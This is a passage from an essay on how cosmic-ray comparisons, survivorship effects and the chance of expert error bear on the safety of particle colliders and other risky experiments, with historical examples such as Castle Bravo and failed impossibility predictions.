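Cosmic rays are protons and heavier nuclei that travel through space, some with far more energy than any accelerator can supply. When a cosmic ray strikes a stationary particle, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, and only the rest can create anything new. A cosmic-ray proton therefore needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match an LHC collision between two protons of 7 × 10¹² electronvolts each. Astronomers have observed cosmic rays with energies up to about 10²⁰ electronvolts.

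If two cosmic rays collide head-on in space, almost all their energy is available to create new particles. Hut and Rees estimated that about 100,000 collisions with at least 10²⁰ electronvolts available, several million times the LHC's figure, have taken place in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now. If any of those collisions had triggered vacuum decay, the resulting bubble would have reached us too, so they concluded that the chance of an accelerator triggering it was completely negligible. Hut later explained in *Vacuum Stability* that this argument covered collisions between elementary particles but not between heavy nuclei, where many particles collide at once. He extended it to heavy nuclei in 1984.

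The calculation behind such a bound is simple. Suppose that an experiment will make *n* collisions, and that *N* collisions at least as dangerous have already happened naturally without disaster. Then the chance that the experiment causes a disaster is at most about

*n* / *N*.

At the request of Brookhaven's director, Jaffe, Busza, Sandweiss and Wilczek (2000) applied this to the laboratory's collider, RHIC, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They expected RHIC to make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years and estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at similar energies had occurred in our past light cone. The chance of RHIC triggering vacuum decay was therefore below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Very heavy nuclei such as gold are much rarer in cosmic rays than iron, so counting only collisions between such nuclei weakened the limit to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

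Ellis, Giudice and colleagues did a similar count for CERN's own safety review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008). They calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy have hit the Earth since it formed. Each of the LHC's two largest detectors was due to record about 10¹⁷ collisions in its working life, so the Earth has already been through the equivalent of roughly 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun, whose surface is 10,000 times larger, has been through about a billion. For all the stars in the visible universe, the total is about 10³¹ programmes.

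CERN's public page *The safety of the LHC* says, "Nature routinely produces higher energies in cosmic-ray collisions." That is true, but collisions with the same energy can differ in ways that affect whether their products do harm.

### Why speed matters

The Moon is a better test of RHIC's safety than the Earth, because the Earth is shielded by an atmosphere of light gases, while cosmic-ray nuclei can hit the iron in the Moon's soil directly. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray striking the Moon would move at close to the speed of light. It would be about as fragile as an ordinary nucleus, so it would probably break up in further collisions before it came to rest. RHIC's beams have equal energies and opposite directions, so a strangelet produced there could be almost stationary. It might then survive, settle in the surrounding metal and start to grow. The Moon may therefore have lasted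 4.5 billion years only because any strangelets made there moved too fast to be dangerous.

Dar and colleagues thought it contrary to all expectation that collisions would make only slow strangelets, but they wanted a bound that did not depend on theory. They therefore turned to a natural process that works like a collider, the rare almost head-on collisions in space between two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy. Any slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars until the gas collapsed into new stars. Each contaminated star would turn into strange matter and explode much like a supernova.

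Let *p* be the chance that one RHIC collision makes a dangerous slow strangelet. Dar and colleagues calculated that the average star would contain about 10¹⁶*p* of them. A galaxy like ours has about 25 billion stars, and the contamination would be spread over 10 billion years, so about 2.5 × 10¹⁶*p* stars would explode each year. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per galaxy per thousand years, and strangelets could not cause more than half of them without contradicting what is known about supernovae. This puts *p* below 10⁻¹⁹. Over RHIC's planned ten years, the chance of disaster would be less than 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million.

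This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might decay after, say, a thousandth of a second. At RHIC it would have time to stop in solid matter and begin absorbing nuclei, but in space it would decay long before any star formed. The Moon is still good evidence against short-lived strangelets, since a slow one made in lunar soil would be surrounded by rock. A sceptic who wants to avoid both bounds therefore has to assume that strangelets emerge only at low speed and that their lifetime falls within this range.

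Jaffe and colleagues called such assumptions contrived, but admitted that the assumptions left "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger. Even without the assumption about decay, the limit from the Moon depended on which collisions they counted. If iron nuclei at the energies of an older and weaker Brookhaven accelerator were as likely to make strangelets as gold nuclei at RHIC, the chance of disaster was below 2 in 100 billion. The limit rose to 1 in 100,000 if they counted only iron collisions at RHIC's full energy, and there was no limit if they counted only gold collisions at that energy.

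In the end they relied on theory. A strangelet is cold and dense, while a collision between heavy nuclei is extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Using a model that deliberately overestimated production, they expected one negatively charged strangelet of a representative size in about 10⁴⁶ collisions. They also pointed out, correctly, that an assumption that invalidates a bound removes one piece of evidence against the disaster without making the disaster any more likely.

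### Kent's objection

Dar and colleagues described their limit as "safe and stringent" and wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that even limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The physicist Adrian Kent thought both claims plainly wrong. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he multiplied Dar and colleagues' limit, 2 × 10⁻⁸, by the world's population, then about six billion, and found that it allowed up to 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. By the same calculation, the weakest lunar limit in the revised Brookhaven review, 1 in 100,000, allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths.

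This multiplication is a standard step in risk analysis, although Álvaro De Rújula, who co-wrote the first paper, called it "absurd". Kent needed to assume only that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the number of people it would kill on average. He compared the risk with British rules for nuclear waste and suggested that it should be far below 10⁻¹⁵ per year, though what level is acceptable is a separate question.

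The claim about 500 million years was a simpler mistake. The bound allowed a risk of up to 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, which adds up to one expected disaster over that period. The bound was therefore consistent with RHIC probably destroying the Earth during the run.

In a note added in 2015, Kent suggested how the Brookhaven authors might have misjudged their own safety margin. By their original figures, if RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would be about *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, practically zero, so its survival seems enormously reassuring, and it is overwhelming evidence against a near-certain disaster. But if RHIC had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Its survival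 is therefore very weak evidence against a risk that small.

Kent did not claim that RHIC was dangerous. He stressed that a bound is not an estimate, and that the true risk could well be zero. The figure of one in 50 million depends on how many suitable collisions astronomers can account for, and would have been smaller if the galaxy had contained more heavy cosmic rays. Kent left aside the theoretical case against strangelets, which most physicists found convincing. He objected that the physicists assessing the risk had presented the bounds as sufficient without it. He was right about the bounds, and the Brookhaven authors in effect conceded this when they removed the reassuring phrases from their second version and said that they would not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

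He also asked that future reviews include experts with no stake in the experiment. Four of the five people who wrote CERN's 2008 review worked in CERN's theory division.

### What dense stars add

By then the argument for dismissing the danger from black holes had changed. In 1999 Brookhaven's reviewers could dismiss them because gravity in a RHIC collision was too weak by a factor of 10²². Theories with extra dimensions weakened that assurance for the LHC, and a 2003 CERN report relied instead on Hawking's prediction that small black holes evaporate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) presents this history as evidence that the safety question was more complex than the public assurances suggested.

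The prediction has strong support. Quantum theory implies that whatever ordinary particles can create can also decay back into ordinary particles, and such a black hole should do so in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. But no experiment has been sensitive enough to detect Hawking radiation directly. Giddings and Mangano (2008) therefore asked, in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, what would happen if the prediction were false.

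The same problem of speed arises with black holes. A black hole made by a cosmic ray hitting the Earth or the Sun would move at nearly the speed of light. If it had an electric charge, electrical forces would stop it inside, so the survival of the Earth and the Sun would be evidence of safety. A neutral one would pass straight through. Most neutral black holes from the LHC would also escape from the Earth, but a few might be slow enough for its gravity to hold them.

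White dwarfs and neutron stars are useful evidence because they are so dense. A white dwarf is the remnant of a burnt-out star, with about the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is even denser. Giddings and Mangano calculated that white dwarfs of suitable mass would stop even a fast neutral black hole. The black hole would then begin to consume the star, yet astronomers know of white dwarfs and neutron stars that are at least a billion years old.

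The argument has to cover every possible rate of growth, because a slow-growing black hole might leave the stars intact for a billion years and still threaten the Earth. The rate depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger, extra-dimensional form to its ordinary one. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth could not grow to a significant size before the end of the Sun's life. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the old dense stars. The two ranges cover every distance, and both arguments apply between about 1.5 and 20 nanometres.

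Giddings and Mangano assumed that a microscopic black hole would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars. They could set these limits without knowing what happens inside the black hole, because to grow large it would have to draw in matter from well outside itself, where physicists understand the forces. They also assumed, despite growing evidence to the contrary, that the most energetic cosmic rays were mainly heavy nuclei, which would make fewer black holes than protons would.

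Ellis and colleagues adopted this argument in CERN's review. For strangelets, they instead used measurements from RHIC, which had by then been running for years. The particles from its collisions fitted a model in which strangelets are harder to make at higher energies, so the LHC should make fewer than RHIC, if either makes any. Because this evidence came from RHIC itself and not from nature, it could not have helped anyone decide whether to switch RHIC on.

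A cosmic-ray bound for one collider may not hold for a more powerful one, because cosmic rays become rarer as their energy increases. When physicists proposed a collider with about seven times the LHC's energy, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) redid the calculation in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*. They ruled out the production of stable charged black holes and looked for other ways nature might make neutral ones.

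### Would anyone be here to notice?

The Earth's survival is flawed evidence that an experiment is safe, because if a cosmic ray had destroyed the Earth a billion years ago, nobody would be here to record it. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, imagine that disasters sterilise a typical region of space every 10,000 years. Almost every planet would be sterilised early, but any observers would live on one of the few that had escaped, and they would see a long history without such a disaster. The Earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions equivalent to 100,000 LHC programmes is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) makes a similar point about asteroid impacts and other natural catastrophes, because any intelligent species will find that its past allowed it to evolve.

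One remedy is to look at objects whose destruction would have left us alive. If Mars had become a black hole, its gravity would still disturb the orbits of the other planets, and astronomers would have found an unseen mass where a planet should be. They have found none in the solar system, and they see many stars more than 10 billion years old. We would also have survived the destruction of the dense stars in Giddings and Mangano's argument.

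Vacuum decay gets round the remedy, because its bubble travels at close to the speed of light. We could not see it destroy another star and live to report it, since the bubble would arrive almost together with the light. For this case Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Suppose that a given region of space survives for an average time *τ* before a bubble destroys it. The chance that it lasts for a time *t* is

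*e*^(−*t*/*τ*).

If *τ* were one billion years, a region would be about 55 times as likely to survive for 5 billion years as for 9 billion. Habitable planets had already formed in large numbers by 5 billion years, so most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. It would be a remarkable coincidence for us to live on one that formed so late. From estimates of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that *τ* is more than 1.1 billion years.

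Kent objected in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the date of the Earth's formation gives no evidence about disasters that strike only existing planets. A black hole that passes through a cloud of gas before any planet forms there does not stop one from forming later. If such disasters happen at a constant rate, early and late planets are equally likely to survive their first few billion years, whatever the rate. He was right, but Tegmark and Bostrom could still cite the survival of other planets and old stars as evidence about black holes and strangelets. His objection does not apply to vacuum decay, which would destroy a region whether or not it contained planets yet.

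Their last step is weaker because it relies on the Brookhaven review's claim that natural disasters of these kinds should be at least 1,000 times as frequent as ones caused by accelerators. From this they concluded that the annual accelerator risk was below 10⁻¹². Kent replied that the ratio was only about 10 on the review's most cautious assumptions. He also denied that a risk of one in a trillion per year was "reassuringly small" when the loss would include everyone alive and all future generations.

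### Technologies with no natural counterpart

A natural process can put an upper limit on an experiment's risk only if it is at least as severe as the experiment in every respect that affects the harm. For colliders, physicists had to match the type of nucleus and the speed of the product as well as the energy. The arrangement of the particles can matter too. In *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, Strumia (2023) calculated that about 1,000 Higgs bosons packed together at high energy could set off vacuum decay. Random collisions almost never produce such a cluster, so cosmic rays are safe. But Strumia also speculated about making a wave of Higgs bosons shaped to converge on one point. We can learn almost nothing about the safety of a machine that could do that from the number of cosmic rays that have struck the Moon.

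The natural events must also be numerous enough for the limit to be useful, and any disaster among them must be one that we could survive and that would leave visible evidence. Colliders can meet all these conditions because they reproduce, in one place, collisions that already happen throughout the universe. Bethe had the stars as a partial natural comparison for the burning atmosphere.

Tegmark and Bostrom state that their bounds do not in general cover disasters that become possible only once somebody has developed a technology, and they name nuclear war, engineered microbes and nanotechnology as examples. Nobody has found mirror bacteria in nature, for instance, so there is no count *N* to put into the calculation. The same is true of Drexler's replicators and of an AI far more capable than any person. Bacteria have copied themselves for more than three billion years without turning the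 world into bacteria. This is some evidence about replicators that use the chemistry of life, but very little evidence about machines built from other materials.

Engineered viruses are an intermediate case. Natural viruses mutate constantly, and the human species has survived all of them so far, although the survivorship problem weakens that evidence too. At best, the record puts an upper limit on the danger from viruses that arise and spread naturally. A designer could combine features that rarely or never occur together in a natural virus, and someone who wanted to cause a pandemic could release that virus in many airports on the same day.

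## How far can a proof of safety be trusted?

The calculation that air cannot burn and the count of cosmic-ray collisions are reassuring only if the physicists got them right. Suppose experts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that this is the chance of a catastrophe *if the experts' argument is sound*. The experts cannot allow for a mistake they don't know they have made, and the chance of such a mistake is probably much larger than one in a billion, since many of a billion seemingly watertight arguments would have hidden flaws.

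### Adding the chance of a mistake

To allow for mistakes, Ord and colleagues use a standard rule of probability:

*P*(disaster) = *P*(disaster | argument sound) × *P*(argument sound) + *P*(disaster | argument unsound) × *P*(argument unsound).

The vertical bar means "given that". *P*(disaster | argument sound) is the risk the experts calculated. *P*(argument sound) is the chance that their argument holds up, and *P*(argument unsound) is the chance that it doesn't, so these two add up to one. *P*(disaster | argument unsound) is how likely the disaster would be if the argument were worthless, and it is usually the hardest of the four to estimate.

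Suppose that the calculated risk is one in a billion and the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being unsound. The total risk then depends on how likely the disaster would be if the argument failed:

| Risk if the argument is unsound | Risk added by possible error | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion | about 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | about 2 in a billion |
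| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

If the disaster would be no more likely with the safety argument wrong, the possibility of error makes almost no difference. If the disaster would then have a one in a million chance, the total risk doubles, and at higher chances the experts' figure soon stops mattering. Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand in their example, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the experts' figure. If the disaster happened in that case, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the experts' argument had been unsound.

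A smaller calculated risk would hardly lower the total in Ord and colleagues' example. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the study of black holes and dense stars, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC in a talk at Oxford. Replacing the example's one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ lowers the total only from 1.001 in a million to 1 in a million. The total is still one in a million if an expert calls the disaster impossible and so sets the calculated risk to zero.

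When the calculated risk is one in a billion, allowing for error nearly always raises the figure, because the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. For most other estimates, a mistake could just as easily have made the risk look too high. The correction matters only when the calculated risk is tiny and the loss enormous. It might raise a 10 per cent risk to only 10.001 per cent, and an extra one in a million chance of a house fire is too small to act on.

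### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues look for mistakes in three places. To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers start with a theory, such as Newton's law of gravity. They use it to build a model, which includes the asteroid's position, speed and mass but may leave out details such as its inner structure. Then they calculate its path. The argument is sound only if the theory and the model are adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question, and the calculation is correct. If slips in calculation are unrelated to the choice of theory and model,

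*P*(argument sound) = *P*(theory adequate) × *P*(model adequate | theory adequate) × *P*(calculation correct).

Calculation errors are the easiest to count. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. A bug in a standard search routine for the programming language Java went unnoticed for nine years because it affected only very long lists. Nobody has reliable figures for such errors in risk assessment, so Ord and colleagues looked at hospitals, where people have strong reasons to calculate correctly. The studies they cite imply that 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses are wrong. They guess that risk assessors do better, but not enormously better, and suggest a one in a thousand chance of a mistake in each simple calculation. In 2004 García-Berthou and Alcaraz found errors, mostly from rounding or copying, in about 11 per cent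 of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

Ord and colleagues used retractions, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper, to estimate how often whole papers are seriously wrong. In 2007 Cokol and colleagues found that journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large medical database. They estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Most retractions are for honest mistakes rather than misconduct. Because a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted, Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a minimum for the rate of serious error.

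All these figures date from 2008 or earlier, and none measures how often proofs of safety fail. Most rounding mistakes don't reverse a conclusion, and a safety report on a famous machine may get far more checking than an ordinary medical paper. One in a thousand is a reasonable guess at the chance of a serious flaw, but it could easily be ten times too high or too low.

Longer arguments leave more room for mistakes. Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to put a limit on the danger from strangelets. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing a mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that, in general, when every step has to hold, the doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the steps, even if the mistakes are related. They no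 longer recommend this sum for most safety arguments because it is very pessimistic and ignores how steps can support one another.

Dar and colleagues calculated that the strangelet risk was at most two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues wrote that the 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake would easily overshadow that risk. But it adds more than the calculated risk only if the yearly chance of disaster, given a mistake, is above roughly one in a million.

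Errors of theory are harder to estimate because they come from something nobody suspects. Ord and colleagues give the example of Lord Kelvin, who used the flow of heat to estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than one per cent of its true age. His calculation left out the heat from radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about.

### The Castle Bravo test

Ord and colleagues chose Castle Bravo as their example of a failed model. The United States exploded this hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, its designers predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, the largest of any American nuclear test. Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (2013) reports that fallout reached inhabited atolls within hours and exposed about 665 islanders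 to too much radiation. Fallout also landed on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

The extra energy is usually attributed to unexpected tritium produced in the bomb's fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium. Tritium is a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. Lithium has two stable forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7, and a neutron that strikes lithium-6 produces tritium. Only 37 to 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, according to the website Nuclear Weapon Archive, and the designers are usually said to have expected almost nothing from the rest, which was lithium-7. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 too, which makes tritium and frees a neutron that can go on to make more.

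Physicists knew little about this reaction. On the day of the test, a journal published one of the first measurements of it. The measurement covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen and was about a seventh of the modern value. By July, Los Alamos scientists had raised their estimate more than sixfold.

Yet the explanation is false, according to Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. They report that modern computer codes at Los Alamos, where both work, show lithium-7 adding little to Bravo's yield. Colleagues at the Livermore laboratory checked this at their request and got similar results with their own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other weakness in the 1954 calculations, perhaps in how they described materials under extreme heat and pressure. Few documents explain how anyone resolved the discrepancy at the time,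 so the real cause may never be known.

Ord and colleagues had therefore repeated a mistaken explanation. Their conclusion holds despite this error, because the designers did underestimate the explosion by a factor of about two, whatever the reason.

The designers had also allowed for a bigger explosion than the usual story suggests. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives 8 megatons as the most they thought possible. Kunkle and Ristvet cite a message of 18 February 1954 in which the designers put the upper limit at about 15 megatons, a yield "not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". The message is better evidence than a later summary because it was written before the test, although Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet for the defence agency that published their history. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had assumed an even higher yield when setting safe distances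 for aircraft, which may have saved the crews.

No such margin protected the islanders from fallout. At a midnight briefing before the test, the commanders discussed Rongelap, one of the nearest inhabited atolls, and judged that the winds were too slow to carry fallout that far. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached it even if the yield had been as expected. A 7-megaton test a few weeks later produced a cloud of nearly the same height and width. The Bravo device also stood on a reef, so its cloud was full of coral debris that fell quickly. If Kunkle and Ristvet are right, a mistake in the argument about fallout harmed the islanders, and a perfect prediction of the yield would not have corrected it.

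### How much danger does a flaw leave?

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the LHC. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, the risk of destroying the Earth, which then had about 6.5 billion people, would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. If CERN's safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without further argument, and concluded that CERN's report should not be the final word.

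But a failed argument for safety is not an argument for danger, as the Brookhaven reviewers noted about their own bounds. Even if the calculation about dense stars contained a mistake, the LHC could produce a dangerous black hole only if space has extra dimensions of a suitable kind, and black holes form at the collider's energy, fail to evaporate and grow fast enough to do harm. The mistake would make none of these conditions more likely. The chance of disaster given a flaw should therefore be about what a well-informed person would have estimated if nobody had made the argument. For a danger that depends on so much unproven physics, that chance could be far below 0.15 per cent.

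An error of theory could be more serious, because physicists rely on the same theories when they judge that black holes would evaporate. If they have misunderstood gravity at very short distances, several of the conditions for disaster could become more likely together. Anyone who puts the chance of disaster if the proof is flawed at one in a billion has to explain why such an error would not matter. An estimate of one in a thousand also needs a reason, because we can't derive a number from the mere possibility that the experts are wrong.

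The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom showed that its safety argument had ignored the survivorship problem. Ord and colleagues count this as a proven flaw in an important safety argument. After correcting for it, Tegmark and Bostrom still found the risk to be tiny.

### When two arguments share a mistake

A second argument can greatly reduce the risk from error if it would still hold when the first fails. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being unsound and their flaws are unrelated, both will be unsound one time in a million. But if one in ten of the flaws that invalidate one argument would also invalidate the other, both will be unsound one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

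Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for using several arguments about black holes. The evidence from dense stars, for instance, applies even if the theory that black holes evaporate is wrong.

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) studied how much a second argument adds to confidence in safety-critical software. They imagined a safety system that has passed every test and has also been proved to match its specification. In one plausible example, adding the proof cut the doubt left after testing to a third. The two arguments are not independent, because if the specification is wrong, a program that matches it may still be dangerous, and testers may be checking its results against the wrong answers. Littlewood and Wright therefore warn against assuming that two arguments that each justify 90 per cent confidence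 justify 99 per cent together. In some of their examples, a wholly favourable second argument reduced confidence, although they take no position on whether this happens with real experts and systems.

Agreement among safety checks can be weak evidence if one hidden fault would produce it. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault that makes every check come out favourable. Even a million favourable checks then cannot favour safety by more than 10,000 to one, because an unsafe system would pass them all at least that often. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed this effect in archaeology, legal evidence and cryptography. They found that some analyses of numerical tests used in cryptography had underestimated the rate of missed errors by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴. Similarly, a hundred physicists who repeat one calculation from the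 same premises may find an arithmetic error, but they won't discover that a premise is false.

### Can anything still be dismissed?

The formula seems to forbid everything if it is applied without limit. Nobody can prove with complete certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, and even a tiny chance of killing everyone looks like too great a risk to take just to drop a pencil. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this worry, which is usually called "Pascal's mugging". If tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by describing a large enough disaster.

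Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping a pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world as dropping it, so the two fears cancel out. This argument doesn't extend to colliders, because people have described how a collider might cause a disaster.

The rules of probability set another limit. Suppose an assessor allows for expert error by giving every excluded disaster a one in a million chance. She could imagine ten million different machines, each as the one that destroys the Earth. At most one of them can do it, so the probabilities cannot add up to more than one, but hers add up to ten. She must give most of these disasters far less than one in a million, and to decide which deserve more, she needs evidence about how each would happen, which the formula cannot provide.

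Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may be flawed. In their example, a calculated risk of one in a billion still rises to about one in ten million even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and people should take experts' figures at face value. They also argue that people can trust some very small probabilities, since nobody could run a lottery without correctly predicting chances below one in a million.

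### What justifies the word "impossible"

If an expert says that a disaster is physically impossible, the calculated risk is zero, and any remaining risk can come only from error. How far to trust the claim depends on how large a mistake the argument could contain and still hold, whether other evidence supports it, and who has checked it.

A wide margin protects against mistakes in the model and the arithmetic. The designers of Castle Bravo were wrong by a factor of about two. Bethe's margin against a burning atmosphere was at least 10²⁶ even at 20 million degrees, so it would take about 86 errors of Bravo's size, all multiplied together in the same direction, to use it up. But a margin covers only the processes included in the calculation. A chemist in 1890 who calculated the greatest possible power of a bomb from chemical energy would have been wrong however wide the margin.

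Only evidence that doesn't depend on the same theory can protect against an unsuspected process. Bethe's evidence from the stars gave some protection. If a theory of a disaster also predicts smaller, more frequent events, as a theory of asteroid impacts does, assessors can compare it with the record of those events.

Reviewers matter because people tend to find the answer they expect. Ord and colleagues warn that this affects both protesters who look for danger and experts who hope for safety. They recommend that one team assess the risk as objectively as it can while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that the two criticise each other's work over several rounds. Decision-makers also need to listen to the critics. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, engineers were seriously worried about how its seals would behave in the cold. According to Bloomfield and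 Rushby, NASA's managers relied instead on precise risk figures that understated the uncertainty.

Kent wanted reviewers with no stake in the experiment, but the people who know enough to check a collider's safety often work on colliders. Sometimes experts can do the research without knowing which answer would be welcome, as the Oak Ridge physicists did when they measured nitrogen fusion.

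## What do failed predictions about technology prove?

People who are told that a new technology is impossible often reply with a list of experts who wrongly declared that nobody would ever fly, reach space or get power from the atom, and conclude that today's experts are probably wrong too. These lists look like a rough version of the test suggested in the first section, which was to judge a declaration of impossibility by how often similar declarations have turned out to be right. But most of the famous errors look different in the original texts, where the speakers gave reasons that failed in different ways.

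### Comte and the chemistry of the stars

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte argued in his *Cours de philosophie positive* that astronomers could work out the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the heavenly bodies, but could never by any means study their chemical composition. He reasoned that people can observe the stars only by sight, so they can never answer a question about the stars that visual observation cannot settle. Chemists at the time analysed a substance by heating, dissolving and weighing it, which nobody could do to a star.

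Comte was right that astronomers would have to rely on light, but he wrongly assumed that light carries no information about chemistry. Joseph Fraunhofer had already mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight by 1815. Around 1860, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element absorbs and emits particular colours, so astronomers can use the lines to identify the elements in a star.

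Comte could have avoided his mistake about the chemistry of the stars by following his own rule. He wrote that people will sooner or later answer any question that clearly depends only on visual observation, and that they should give up on any question that clearly needs another kind of investigation. When it is unclear which kind a question is, they should suspend judgement until they know more, an attitude he called very rare and very necessary. He even described people with a little learning who accept that astronomers can measure the distance to a planet but deny that they can weigh it. Yet he dismissed the possibility of learning the chemistry of the stars because he could not see how light would help, which was only a reason to suspend judgement.

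### The right law and the wrong machine

Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer of his day, based his doubts about flight on a real law of geometry. His *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901) compares two flying machines of the same design, one twice as large as the other in every dimension. The larger has eight times the weight but only four times the wing area, and its engine is less than eight times as powerful, so small machines have the advantage. Newcomb concluded that the first successful flyer would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that carrying a man would take "some new metal or some new force".

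The geometry is correct, and it does make large aircraft harder to build. But it doesn't give the size at which flight becomes impossible, and Newcomb did not calculate that size. A larger machine can make up for its relatively small wings by flying faster, because lift grows with the square of speed. A machine twice as large in every dimension needs to fly only about 41 per cent faster. That takes a more powerful engine, so whether a large machine could fly depended on how much power engineers could get from an engine of a given weight.

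Newcomb also assumed a particular kind of machine, as Smalley later did with assemblers. He wanted a metal so light and rigid that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board. The Wright brothers, who first flew on 17 December 1903, used materials that were available in 1901. They stretched muslin over wooden frames, braced the two wings with wire and fitted a petrol engine of about 12 horsepower.

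Eight weeks before the Wrights' flight, Newcomb raised another problem in an article that Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) quotes. He wrote that only speed keeps an aeroplane in the air, so a pilot who stopped would fall "a dead mass", and he asked how the pilot could land without wrecking the machine. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal had already shown how in the 1890s. He made about 2,000 glides and landed safely from nearly all of them, although a crash killed him in 1896.

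In 1926 the chemist Alexander Bickerton made a similar mistake when he used the conservation of energy to argue against sending a rocket to the Moon. He calculated that escaping the Earth's gravity takes about 15,000 calories per gram, while nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he considered, supplies less than 1,500. He concluded that the explosive could not lift even itself into space. Both figures are about right, but a rocket burns most of its fuel on the way up instead of lifting it all into space, so many tonnes of fuel can send a small payload to the Moon.

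### Opinions that sound like laws

The physicist Lord Kelvin gave much less of an argument against flight. GreenBiz's *Quote for Sept. 22, 2010* credits him with the line "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible" and dates it to 1895, but gives no source. His documented remarks are less absolute. In 1896 he declined to join the Aeronautical Society because he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation other than ballooning. In 1902 he told a newspaper that no balloon or aeroplane would ever be "practically successful". In both remarks he was predicting what engineers would manage and what people would find useful, without appealing to a law of nature.

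The astronomer Richard Woolley called space travel "utter bilge" when he arrived in Britain in 1956 to become Astronomer Royal. Time magazine reported that he also said nobody would ever put up enough money for it, and that better telescopes would teach astronomers more for the same cost. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite the following year. Woolley's mistake was about what governments would pay for rather than about physics.

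Woolley had gone further twenty years earlier, when he reviewed a book on rockets for *Nature* in 1936. He dismissed sending rockets into space as "essentially impracticable" because of difficulties he considered fundamental. The book had reminded readers that people once thought aeroplanes impossible too, but this did not persuade Woolley. He was wrong about rockets, but the comparison gave him no reason to change his mind. A calculation of how much fuel a rocket needed would have answered him.

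### What Rutherford meant by "moonshine"

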